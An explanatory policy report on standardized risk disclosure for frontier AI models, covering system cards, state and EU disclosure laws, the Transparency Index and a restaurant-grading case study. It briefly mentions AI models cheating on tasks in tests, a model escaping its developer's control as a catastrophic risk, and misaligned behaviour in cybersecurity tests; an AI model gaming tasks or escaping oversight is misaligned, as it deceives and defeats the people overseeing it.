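# Standardized facts for comparing the risk of AI models

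## What makes a fact about an AI model useful for comparing risk?

AI developers usually publish a report when they release a model. For a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, they call this report a system card. It describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Standardized disclosure is the proposal that every developer should report the same facts, measured in the same way and in the same format, so that readers can compare models. Other industries have had such rules for decades. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes how, in the United States, carmakers report fuel economy to a federal agency and food manufacturers have to print nutritional information. AI developers still mostly choose what to test and how to describe it.

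Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI models to draft its discharge letters. The first model's system card reports how well the model finds flaws in software and how often it refuses dangerous questions about biology. The second model's card reports how often the model makes up facts and how it scored on a medical exam. Even if both cards are accurate, neither the hospital nor a regulator can tell from them which model is riskier, because no test appears in both.

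A hospital and a regulator compare the risk of AI models for different purposes. The hospital has to choose a model, decide what to let it do (draft a letter, send it, change a prescription) and work out what to insure. The regulator has to decide which models to scrutinise, which to restrict and which to investigate when something goes wrong.

Mismatches like the one between these two cards are common. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documentation of five frontier models and 100 shorter "model cards" from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They found 947 different section names, with information about how to use a model appearing under 97 of them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the safety topics in a model card depend more on who developed the model than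 on its popularity or technical features. Many of the safety sections give general warnings without explaining how anyone tested for the problem.

### Risk, hazard and exposure

The risk of a harm is its probability over some period multiplied by its severity. If a model could cause several harms, its total risk is the sum *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …, where *p* is the probability of each harm and *s* is its severity.

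A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose text carries biases that hurt some groups more than others. The bias is the hazard, and the risk depends on how likely the bias is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

In disaster planning, exposure means the people, housing and other assets in hazard-prone areas, according to *Exposure* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR). A flood plain where nobody lives or builds has a hazard but almost no risk. For an AI model, exposure means how many people or systems it can affect, and through what kind of access. Disaster planners also consider vulnerability, which PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines as the conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to a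 hazard.

Suppose a model makes one dangerous error in every 10,000 discharge letters. A small hospital that sends 100 letters a week can expect one such error about every two years, while a hospital chain that sends 10,000 a week can expect one every week. The hazard is the same, but the chain's risk is a hundred times higher. If a doctor reads each letter and catches nine errors in ten, the risk falls by a factor of ten with no change to the model. So a developer can report the hazard on a label, but not the hospital's risk, which also depends on how many letters the hospital sends and how well it checks them. A regulator has to add up exposure across everyone who uses the model, which no single buyer can see.

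Even the hazard is hard to measure directly. According to an international scientific assessment that Computer Weekly covered in 2026, benchmark results (scores on standard tests) do not reliably predict risk on their own. Any fact a developer could report is therefore a proxy, a quantity that readers use because it tends to correlate with the risk.

### Six kinds of fact

| Kind of fact | Example | What it bears on |
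|---|---|---|
| Inputs to training | Training compute: the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP | Capability, at one remove |
| Capability | Score on a test of finding software flaws, with the model at its best | How severe a harm the model could cause |
| Behaviour | Share of test runs in which the model cheats on a task it could have done honestly | How likely the model is to do harm that nobody asked for |
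| Safeguards | Share of attempts at misuse that the filters stop | How likely misuse is to succeed |
| Release conditions | Whether anyone can download the model, or only vetted customers can use it | Exposure |
| Incidents | Number of events in which the model caused harm | Harm that has already happened |

The table lists facts roughly in the order they become available. A developer knows the training compute before anyone has used the model, while incidents accumulate only after release. A regulator that wants to act early has to rely on the facts at the top of the table, which are the least closely linked to harm.

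Capability needs extra care because a high score can mean that a model is both more useful and more dangerous. A hospital may pay for a model that reads medical literature well because that skill improves discharge letters, but the same skill may also help someone who wants to make a toxin.

### What the fact describes

A fact can describe the base model (the trained network before anyone adds filters), one dated version, the product that customers use with its safeguards on, or the developer. Disclosures often leave unclear which of these they describe, and the same question can have a different answer for each.

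Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The statement "anyone can use it" is therefore true only of Fable 5.2.

More serious statements can also describe a model either with or without its safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It based this judgement on risk tests of Mythos. A regulator who applied the judgement to Fable would overlook the safeguards that most users meet. Fable's refusals, in turn, don't show what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the base model.

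A model's safeguards can also shift its test scores. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The post attributes the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a test made up of such queries would largely have measured Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

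*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which safeguards were active on each version they tested. That still leaves out much of what a hospital using the model would install. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticizes most system cards for describing only the model and omitting the login controls, logging and usage limits around it.

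### Labels, ratings and certificates

A label is a short disclosure in the same format for every product of its kind, like the nutrition panel on a food packet, and the reader decides how much each fact matters. A rating is somebody's judgement that combines several facts into one grade, like the AAA on a corporate bond. Whether AI facts should be combined into a rating is a separate question. A certificate states that a product or company met a set standard, so it doesn't help the reader choose between two that passed.

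Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, found that US government agencies buying AI often fall back on general certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO standards. These certify a company's organisational practices. Agencies have no comparable certificate for how a model behaves or whether it is biased.

### Why sellers might disclose without a law

An argument in economics called unravelling, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out in 1981, implies that nobody needs to force developers to disclose anything. In a simple example, five developers have models with safety levels from 1 to 5 (the safest). Each developer knows its own level, can prove it at no cost and cannot lie about it. Buyers know only that there is one model at each level.

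1. If all five stay silent, buyers treat them alike and pay for the average, which is 3.
2. The developer at level 5 loses by this, so it publishes its proof.
3. The four silent models now average 2.5. The developer at level 4 is worth more than that, so it publishes too.
4. The average of the rest falls to 2, which brings out the developer at level 3, and then to 1.5, which brings out the developer at level 2.
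5. Only the developer at level 1 is still silent, and buyers correctly conclude that its model is the worst.

If AI markets worked like this, a mandatory label would be a waste of effort. But Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the argument, and at least four look doubtful for AI.

Buyers have to draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders almost always revealed the highest numbers, but some hid middling ones and earned more by doing so, because guessers who heard nothing guessed too high. Guessers improved when they got repeated,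 immediate feedback, which a hospital that buys one AI system every few years will not get.

Buyers of AI first have to notice that a test is missing from a model's documentation. A missing test is easy to overlook when usage information alone can appear under 97 different headings. A fixed format would leave a visible blank in a known place, which is a good reason to want one even if it stays voluntary.

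Standard questions are not enough to make answers comparable. Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 fact sheets that AI vendors had filled in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The form has 23 standard questions, including one on performance. Twenty-one of the 39 vendors gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. None of the vendors that gave results used a public dataset. Many vendors treated the form as marketing, and people at both vendors and agencies accepted that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Even the completed answers were hard to compare because vendors chose their own measurements.

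The second doubtful assumption is that sellers know the quality of what they sell. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A company that is still revising its estimate of its own model's risk cannot simply publish the true level. A duty to disclose could leave sellers knowing even less. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which sellers who must publish everything they find choose to look for less, as a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects. A rule requiring AI developers to publish certain test results would also need to require them to run the tests.

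A useful fact also has to be easy to prove. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published test results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Where developers and outside testers had reported on the same model and test, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside testers' entries contained only 16.6% of them.

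Finally, unravelling depends on buyers being willing to pay for every improvement. A hospital will pay for a model that makes fewer medical errors, but it gains almost nothing from one that refuses to help with a bioweapon, because the harm would fall mostly on strangers. Buyers therefore put little pressure on sellers to disclose facts of the second kind, and only a regulator has a strong reason to ask for them.

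Silence is not always a bad sign. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to advertise their rankings, and the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them. A famous developer might likewise stay silent because it feels it has nothing to prove.

### Six tests of a fact

If developers will not volunteer comparable facts, somebody has to pick which ones to ask for. Six questions help to sort the candidates.

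1. Does it track risk? Models that do worse on the fact should cause more harm at the same exposure, or be able to. Statistics can rarely settle this, since data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain thin for most risks. For rare disasters the case has to rest on an account of how the measured quantity would lead to the harm.

2. Can everyone measure it the same way? Reuel and colleagues looked at cases where several parties had reported the same test for the same model, and counted a disagreement when scores differed by more than 5%. Only 7.2% of all such cases crossed that line. Among the 181 groups of results in which different organisations had reported the same metric, 51.9% did. The threshold ignores ordinary sampling noise, so some of these gaps may mean little.

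3. Is it hard to game? Gaming means improving the reported number without improving the thing it is meant to measure. Report cards on hospitals may have encouraged doctors to avoid the sickest patients, as Dranove and Jin note. A fixed public test is the easiest kind to prepare for, so uniform measurement and resistance to gaming pull against each other.

4. Can an outsider check it? Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second score to compare it with. Independent results were more common for safety tests than for tests of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own.

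5. Does it stay meaningful as models change? Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. A hospital that spent ten weeks studying the September system card would have finished as its subject was replaced. A fact needs a version and a date, and a test that every new model passes no longer separates them.

6. Does someone's decision depend on it? Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, borrow a rule from financial reporting: information is material if leaving it out could change what its main readers decide. They doubt that benchmark scores mean much to investors or policymakers. In a survey of 400 people by Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, 53% of those who build AI products felt that current practice reflects their needs very well, against 49% of policymakers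 and 28% of ordinary users. The policymakers came mainly through the researchers' own contacts, so their figure is the shakiest. For the hospital, how often a model invents a drug dose could decide the purchase, and training compute probably would not. A regulator with fifty new models and staff to examine five might well start with the compute.

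## What are regulators and buyers told about AI models today?

Four laws require developers to disclose facts about advanced AI models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. As of December 2026, only the EU and California requirements are in force. The EU's have applied since August 2, 2025 (European Commission guidelines, 2025), and California's since January 1, 2026 (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

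Congress is still debating its own AI legislation. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
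| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who must disclose | Anyone placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Basic facts | Size, training compute, data, energy, intended uses and others | Release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions, website, contact | Same as California | Same as California |
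| Facts about risk | Test results, for models with "systemic risk" | Summaries of the developer's own assessments, if its revenue is above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California, in machine-readable form |
| Main audience | AI Office on request, and firms that build on the model | The public | The public | The public |
| Fixed unit or method | Units for some fields, but mostly no method | None | None so far, though a new state office can make rules | None |

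### The EU's form

The AI Act requires developers to keep documentation about each general-purpose model. They can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, although signing it is not conclusive proof. Signatories must document everything on the Code's template, the *Model Documentation Form*, but they can use a different layout. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models.

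This form looks more like a label than any other disclosure the four laws require. It has fixed fields in a fixed order, and boxes beside each field show which of three audiences it is for: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, and "downstream providers" (firms that build the model into their own products).

The AI Office, national authorities and downstream firms often get different versions of the same fact. The AI Office can learn the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to two significant figures. Downstream firms get only a range, and the top range is anything above a trillion. For training compute, the AI Office can ask for two significant figures and national authorities for the order of magnitude, but downstream firms aren't told. Those firms do learn the intended uses, the kinds of input and output,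 the type of licence and how the developer cleaned its data, but not how the developer looked for bias in that data, which a company building a tool for hospitals might well want to know.

The form specifies units more often than methods. Developers report training energy in megawatt-hours and compute in floating-point operations, but they describe their own methods for measuring or estimating each. The Commission has the power to set methods later, and its guidelines already include an annex on training compute.

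The form's figures for inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers, share a unit but may not be comparable, because each developer chooses the task and hardware for the measurement. The form's example is generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments) on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. If one developer follows this example and another reports the figure for a million tokens, the second developer's model will appear to need about ten times as much computation, even if the two models are identical. A reader would need both developers' measurement notes to correct for this.

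Many other fields are free text with a suggested length: 20 words on the model's architecture, 200 on its intended uses and 400 on how the developer trained it. Two developers could fill these in honestly and report almost none of the same facts.

The form has no field for test results. Developers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluations and the results, but the Code covers this in a separate chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained no key performance indicators and stated that none were expected in the final version.

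The form stays on file, and the AI Office sees it only on request. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary. This suits an investigation of one company, but it works much less well for a regulator choosing which five of fifty new models to examine, because the regulator first needs to see the same facts about all fifty.

Downstream firms get their part of the form without asking. If they request more information to understand the model's abilities and limits, the developer normally has to answer within 14 days. But if the hospital from the previous section buys a finished tool for writing discharge letters, its supplier counts as the downstream firm and the hospital does not. The hospital then depends on the supplier choosing to pass the information on, and the supplier may have promised to keep some of it confidential.

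The public is entitled to very little of this. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of their documentation, but requires them only to publish contact details for requests. The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Slaughter and May, a law firm, says one of the summary's key aims is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* lets developers write the summary as a narrative. The summary may help a novelist find out whether a developer used her books, but it won't help anyone compare the risks of two models.

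### California's summaries

California relies much more on publication. SB 53's disclosure section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The basic report has seven items:

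1. the developer's website
2. a way for people to contact the developer
3. the model's release date
4. the languages it supports
5. the kinds of output it produces
6. its intended uses
7. any general restrictions on its use

None of the seven is a measurement. Together they would tell the hospital roughly as much as the model's sales page.

Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their "frontier AI framework". They must also publish the framework itself, which describes how they find and manage catastrophic risks. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) gives the cut-off for large developers as $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates.

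The developer carries out the assessments under its own framework, so it chooses the tests and sets the thresholds for concern. The framework also describes how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill does not prescribe any particular standards for the disclosures, so two developers can comply in full without running any of the same tests.

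The laws also define risk narrowly. California's law covers events that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The New York and Illinois laws list the ways a model could cause such a disaster: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. They also require the harm to come from a single incident. A model that put the wrong drug dose in one letter out of every 10,000 could hurt many patients over the years without meeting that definition.

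Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. A reader can therefore usually tell a redaction from a test the developer never ran. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

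Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The public report does not include this information. Developers send the summaries every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. This fills a gap, since a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it. However, the office receives only a summary, and the company chooses what assessment to do.

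A serious argument for leaving so much open is that AI is changing too fast for anyone to write good detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence in the meantime. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. If a legislature had fixed a list of tests in 2023, it would probably have picked ones that every current model passes. Letting somebody update the list would address that without giving each company its own list. Evidence that companies gather in incompatible ways will be hard to use when lawmakers write the detailed rules. According to the report, even the level of detail in the frameworks remains an open question.

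### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* opens with findings that the information developers volunteer is inconsistent and insufficient. The findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The Act asks for the same seven basic items and four summaries as California does.

This was partly the result of a bargain. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the Act into line with California's law. But New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk topic, while California requires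 it to describe only how the company "approaches" them, and the effect of New York's wording will depend on who enforces it.

The more promising part is a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. From January, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file with the office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must follow the office's prescribed form and contain all the information it requires. The items the Act lists are administrative: company names, addresses, major owners and three people to contact. But the department has broad rulemaking power, so the office might be able to add standard facts about models without a new law. It is not yet clear whether the office can do this or wants to.

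The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of this and also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". A program could then collect every developer's summary and flag missing topics. But neither a program nor a human reader could put the results on one scale when, for example, one summary reports the share of questions a model answered correctly and another reports how many hours a model saved a test subject.

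Illinois requires a large developer's summaries to describe assessments under its safety framework, but it won't require the framework itself until January 2028, when annual outside audits also begin. The section on transparency reports has no matching delay. This may matter little in practice, because California already requires large developers to have a framework.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they amount to a national standard because the developers they cover operate nationwide. This is true of the duties, since a developer can satisfy all three states with one report. But the facts in that report are no easier to compare with another developer's than they were under California's law alone.

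### What system cards contain

All three states let a developer use its system card to meet the reporting duty, so the card remains the main public source on a frontier model's risks. System cards developed from the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document on a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people.

Developers publish plenty of test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tend to test their flagship models extensively, but often explain little about their methods and give too little detail for an outsider to repeat the work. Only some let outsiders evaluate a model before release. None of the 13 companies assessed adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may reproduce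 memorized answers, so this omission makes almost every score harder to interpret.

Biological weapons are a good subject for comparison because several developers reported in their 2025 model cards that they needed safeguards to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Newer models have since replaced the ones described there, but the cards show what happens when companies assess the same danger separately.

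In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for stronger protections, and applied them. In July, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent relied largely on questions about biology and laboratory work, along with testing by outside experts. OpenAI treated the system as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert level, which Google sets below the capability level it considers critical.

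A careful reader would learn from these cards that all three companies were worried, and a regulator could reasonably have acted on that. But the cards don't show which model would have helped an attacker most. A difference between two groups' plans, a collection of exam scores and an alert level have no common scale. Each company also has its own threshold for concern, so the same verdict from all three could have meant different things.

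### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose. Researchers, mostly at American universities, draw up 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports the amount of compute it used for training. They check what each company has disclosed, let the company respond, and award a point for each indicator it satisfies. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company gets the same point for publishing an alarming result as for publishing a good one.

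In the 2025 edition of the index, 13 companies scored 40.69 on average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. These gaps are a problem for regulators because data on use is the closest thing to a measure of exposure.

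The average fell by 17 points within a year, from 58 in 2024. Some companies did become far more secretive, with Meta's score falling by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. But several things about the index changed at the same time, which makes the drop in the average hard to interpret.

Wan and colleagues added new indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them, and merged or split some of the old ones. Totals from before and after the change are not directly comparable, even though there are still 100 indicators.

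The 2025 average also covers a different group of companies than the 2024 average. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were included for the first time, and all three scored below the average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 46. Other companies, including Germany's Aleph Alpha, had dropped out since 2024, which also changed the average.

The index also changed how it collected information. In 2024 every company in it submitted a report about itself, and many included information they had never published. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A company's score therefore reflects the effort it put into the index as well as how open it normally is.

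The researchers explain the changes openly and had good reasons for them, since an index limited to the 2023 questions would miss much of what matters now. But anyone who updates a standard disclosure will face the same choice between keeping the questions current and keeping the results comparable. One solution is to track individual facts instead of total scores. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but in 2025 it no longer disclosed its training compute. That is a clear step backwards, regardless of how the other 99 indicators changed. Another solution is to score the same companies on both the old and new questions for one year, so that readers can see how much of any change in scores comes from the new questions.

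Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the index's ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain nothing from an outstanding one, which would contradict the unravelling argument.

### What buyers can ask for

The three most open companies in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Thirteen companies are too few to prove much, but customers who negotiate contracts plausibly get more answers than those who accept standard terms. Still, Kuehnert and colleagues' study of fact sheets for state and local governments showed that buyers do not always get the information they need by asking for it.

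The US federal government is a much bigger customer than any city or state. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies that buy large language models to ask vendors, at a minimum, for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies could ask for more if needed, including details of how the vendor had evaluated the model. The guidance carried out an order against ideological bias in government AI and was not meant as a general safety check. It makes a card a normal part of a sale but doesn't specify what the card should contain, so a vendor can submit whichever card it has already written.

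US health regulators specified in more detail what must be disclosed. In December 2023, the health department finalised a rule known as HTI-1 that covered predictive tools in electronic health records, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. From January 2025, federally certified record systems had to let users see 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools that came with them, including each tool's purpose, the data behind it, known risks, and results on validity and fairness.

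That is close to the sheet our hospital would want, and the hospital gets it directly, rather than only its supplier getting it. But it has the same weakness as the other forms, because the rule set the topics and let developers choose which measures of validity and fairness to report. Two sepsis tools could fill in the same field with different statistics from different groups of patients. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a broader cut to its certification rules.

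### Two designs for a short sheet

A form with dozens of fields is too much for many buyers, and two proposals for something shorter are very different. In 2023 Eli Sherman and Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risk, proposed "AI Risk Profiles". Each profile would have nine headings for types of risk, including misuse, bias, privacy, security and long-term risk. Under each heading, it would describe the risk and what the developer had done about it.

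Matt Perault's *AI Model Facts* first considers the burden on the developer. Perault wrote it for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in keeping their legal costs down. The proposed fact sheet has six items: the date when the model's training data ends, the release date, the supported languages, the location of the company's headquarters, links to the terms of service, and scores on standard benchmarks. The benchmarks would be compulsory only if they were established, undisputed, and cheap enough for a startup to run easily. Disclosing any other safety information would stay voluntary.

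Perault argues that mandatory disclosure rules burden startups more than large companies, because a large company has lawyers and a policy team to check disclosures for errors, while a startup may have neither. He also argues that forcing companies to speculate about future harms makes them express contested opinions, which may violate the US Constitution.

The cost argument is reasonable for a law that covers every developer, but it is weaker against the laws that states have since passed. Those laws apply only to models trained with a very large amount of compute, and they require the risk summaries only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller frontier developer in California must provide the seven basic items, which are about as easy to produce as Perault's six. Perault would ask that developer for benchmark scores, which California doesn't require.

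The argument about speculation applies better to some safety facts than to others. A developer's estimate of the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe is a judgement that honest experts could dispute, whereas the share of dangerous requests the model refused in a specified test is a measurement. *AI Model Facts* leaves out both, unless the measurement comes from an undisputed benchmark. By the time a benchmark is undisputed, developers have usually had years to prepare for it, and the leading models may all score near the top.

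The Risk Profile covers the subjects that the hospital and the regulator care about, but mostly in prose, so a careful developer that describes a risk at length could look worse than a careless one that barely mentions it. Every developer would at least report Perault's release date in the same way.

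## When have mandatory labels changed what buyers and sellers do?

Standardized facts about AI models would reduce risk only if people acted on them, for example if buyers chose safer models or developers improved theirs. Restaurants and food companies have had mandatory labels long enough for researchers to measure how both buyers and sellers respond. Supporters of disclosure most often cite a success story from Los Angeles.

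### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later Los Angeles County's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a hygiene grade, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors already scored every restaurant out of 100. Under the new rule they also issued a card for the window showing the grade: A for 90 or above, B for 80 to 89, C for 70 to 79, and just the numerical score for anything below 70.

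*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied the change using records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California from 1995 to 1999.

Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90. Jin and Leslie estimated that two changes to the county's scoring rules added about ten points, and that the cards added 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where display was compulsory. Comparing the averages before and after would have overstated the cards' effect more than threefold.

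Customers also began to respond to the grades. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the gain from displaying an A was nearly $15,000 a year.

At first, each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make display compulsory. In cities that had not done so, restaurants received a card but did not have to display it. Scores there rose by 3.25 points, almost as much as under the mandate. This might mean that a standard format accounts for most of the improvement, but Jin and Leslie warned that restaurants may have been preparing for a mandate they expected. Customers in these cities did not clearly avoid restaurants that showed no card. Revenue at restaurants with a B or C was not significantly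 different from revenue at those with an A, perhaps because people assumed that a restaurant with no card was still waiting for its inspection, a mistake much like the one the guessers made in the laboratory test of unravelling.

The study became famous for finding that, after the cards were introduced, hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles were about 20% lower than Jin and Leslie would otherwise have expected.

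### The salmonella outbreak

To work out what to expect, Jin and Leslie used two comparisons: the rest of California, which had not just introduced grades, and other digestive disorders such as ulcers, which cleaner kitchens should not affect. Let *F* be the change in foodborne admissions after January 1998 and *D* the change in admissions for other digestive disorders. The effect of grading is then

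(*F* in Los Angeles − *F* elsewhere) − (*D* in Los Angeles − *D* elsewhere).

The first bracket removes anything that changed food poisoning across the whole state. The second removes anything that changed Los Angeles's digestive admissions in general. The remainder is the effect of the grades, if food poisoning in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same path as elsewhere.

Even without the grade cards, illness in southern California probably would not have followed the same trend as in the north. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 1983–2009 and added decades of illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law. These records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state, peaking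 around 1994. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and infections were already falling steeply when the grade cards arrived. Northern California saw no similar fall because it had not had the outbreak.

Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, against 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its grading policy in those years (two had graded restaurants for decades), but the analysis found an apparent effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

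The effect disappeared when Ho and colleagues used the rest of Southern California as the comparison. The figures below are changes in the logarithm of admissions, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves almost nothing.

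The original model made the problem worse by assuming a single trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison area, although food poisoning was falling and other disorders were rising. With Southern California as the comparison, that trend is −0.05. Relative to it, food poisoning in Los Angeles appears to have fallen by an extra 0.15 and other disorders to have risen by an extra 0.14. Together these differences produce an apparent effect of grading of about −0.28, a fall of roughly 24%, even though the two areas barely differ in the data.

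In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended a narrower version of their conclusion. They found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and Northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might also have reached nearby counties.

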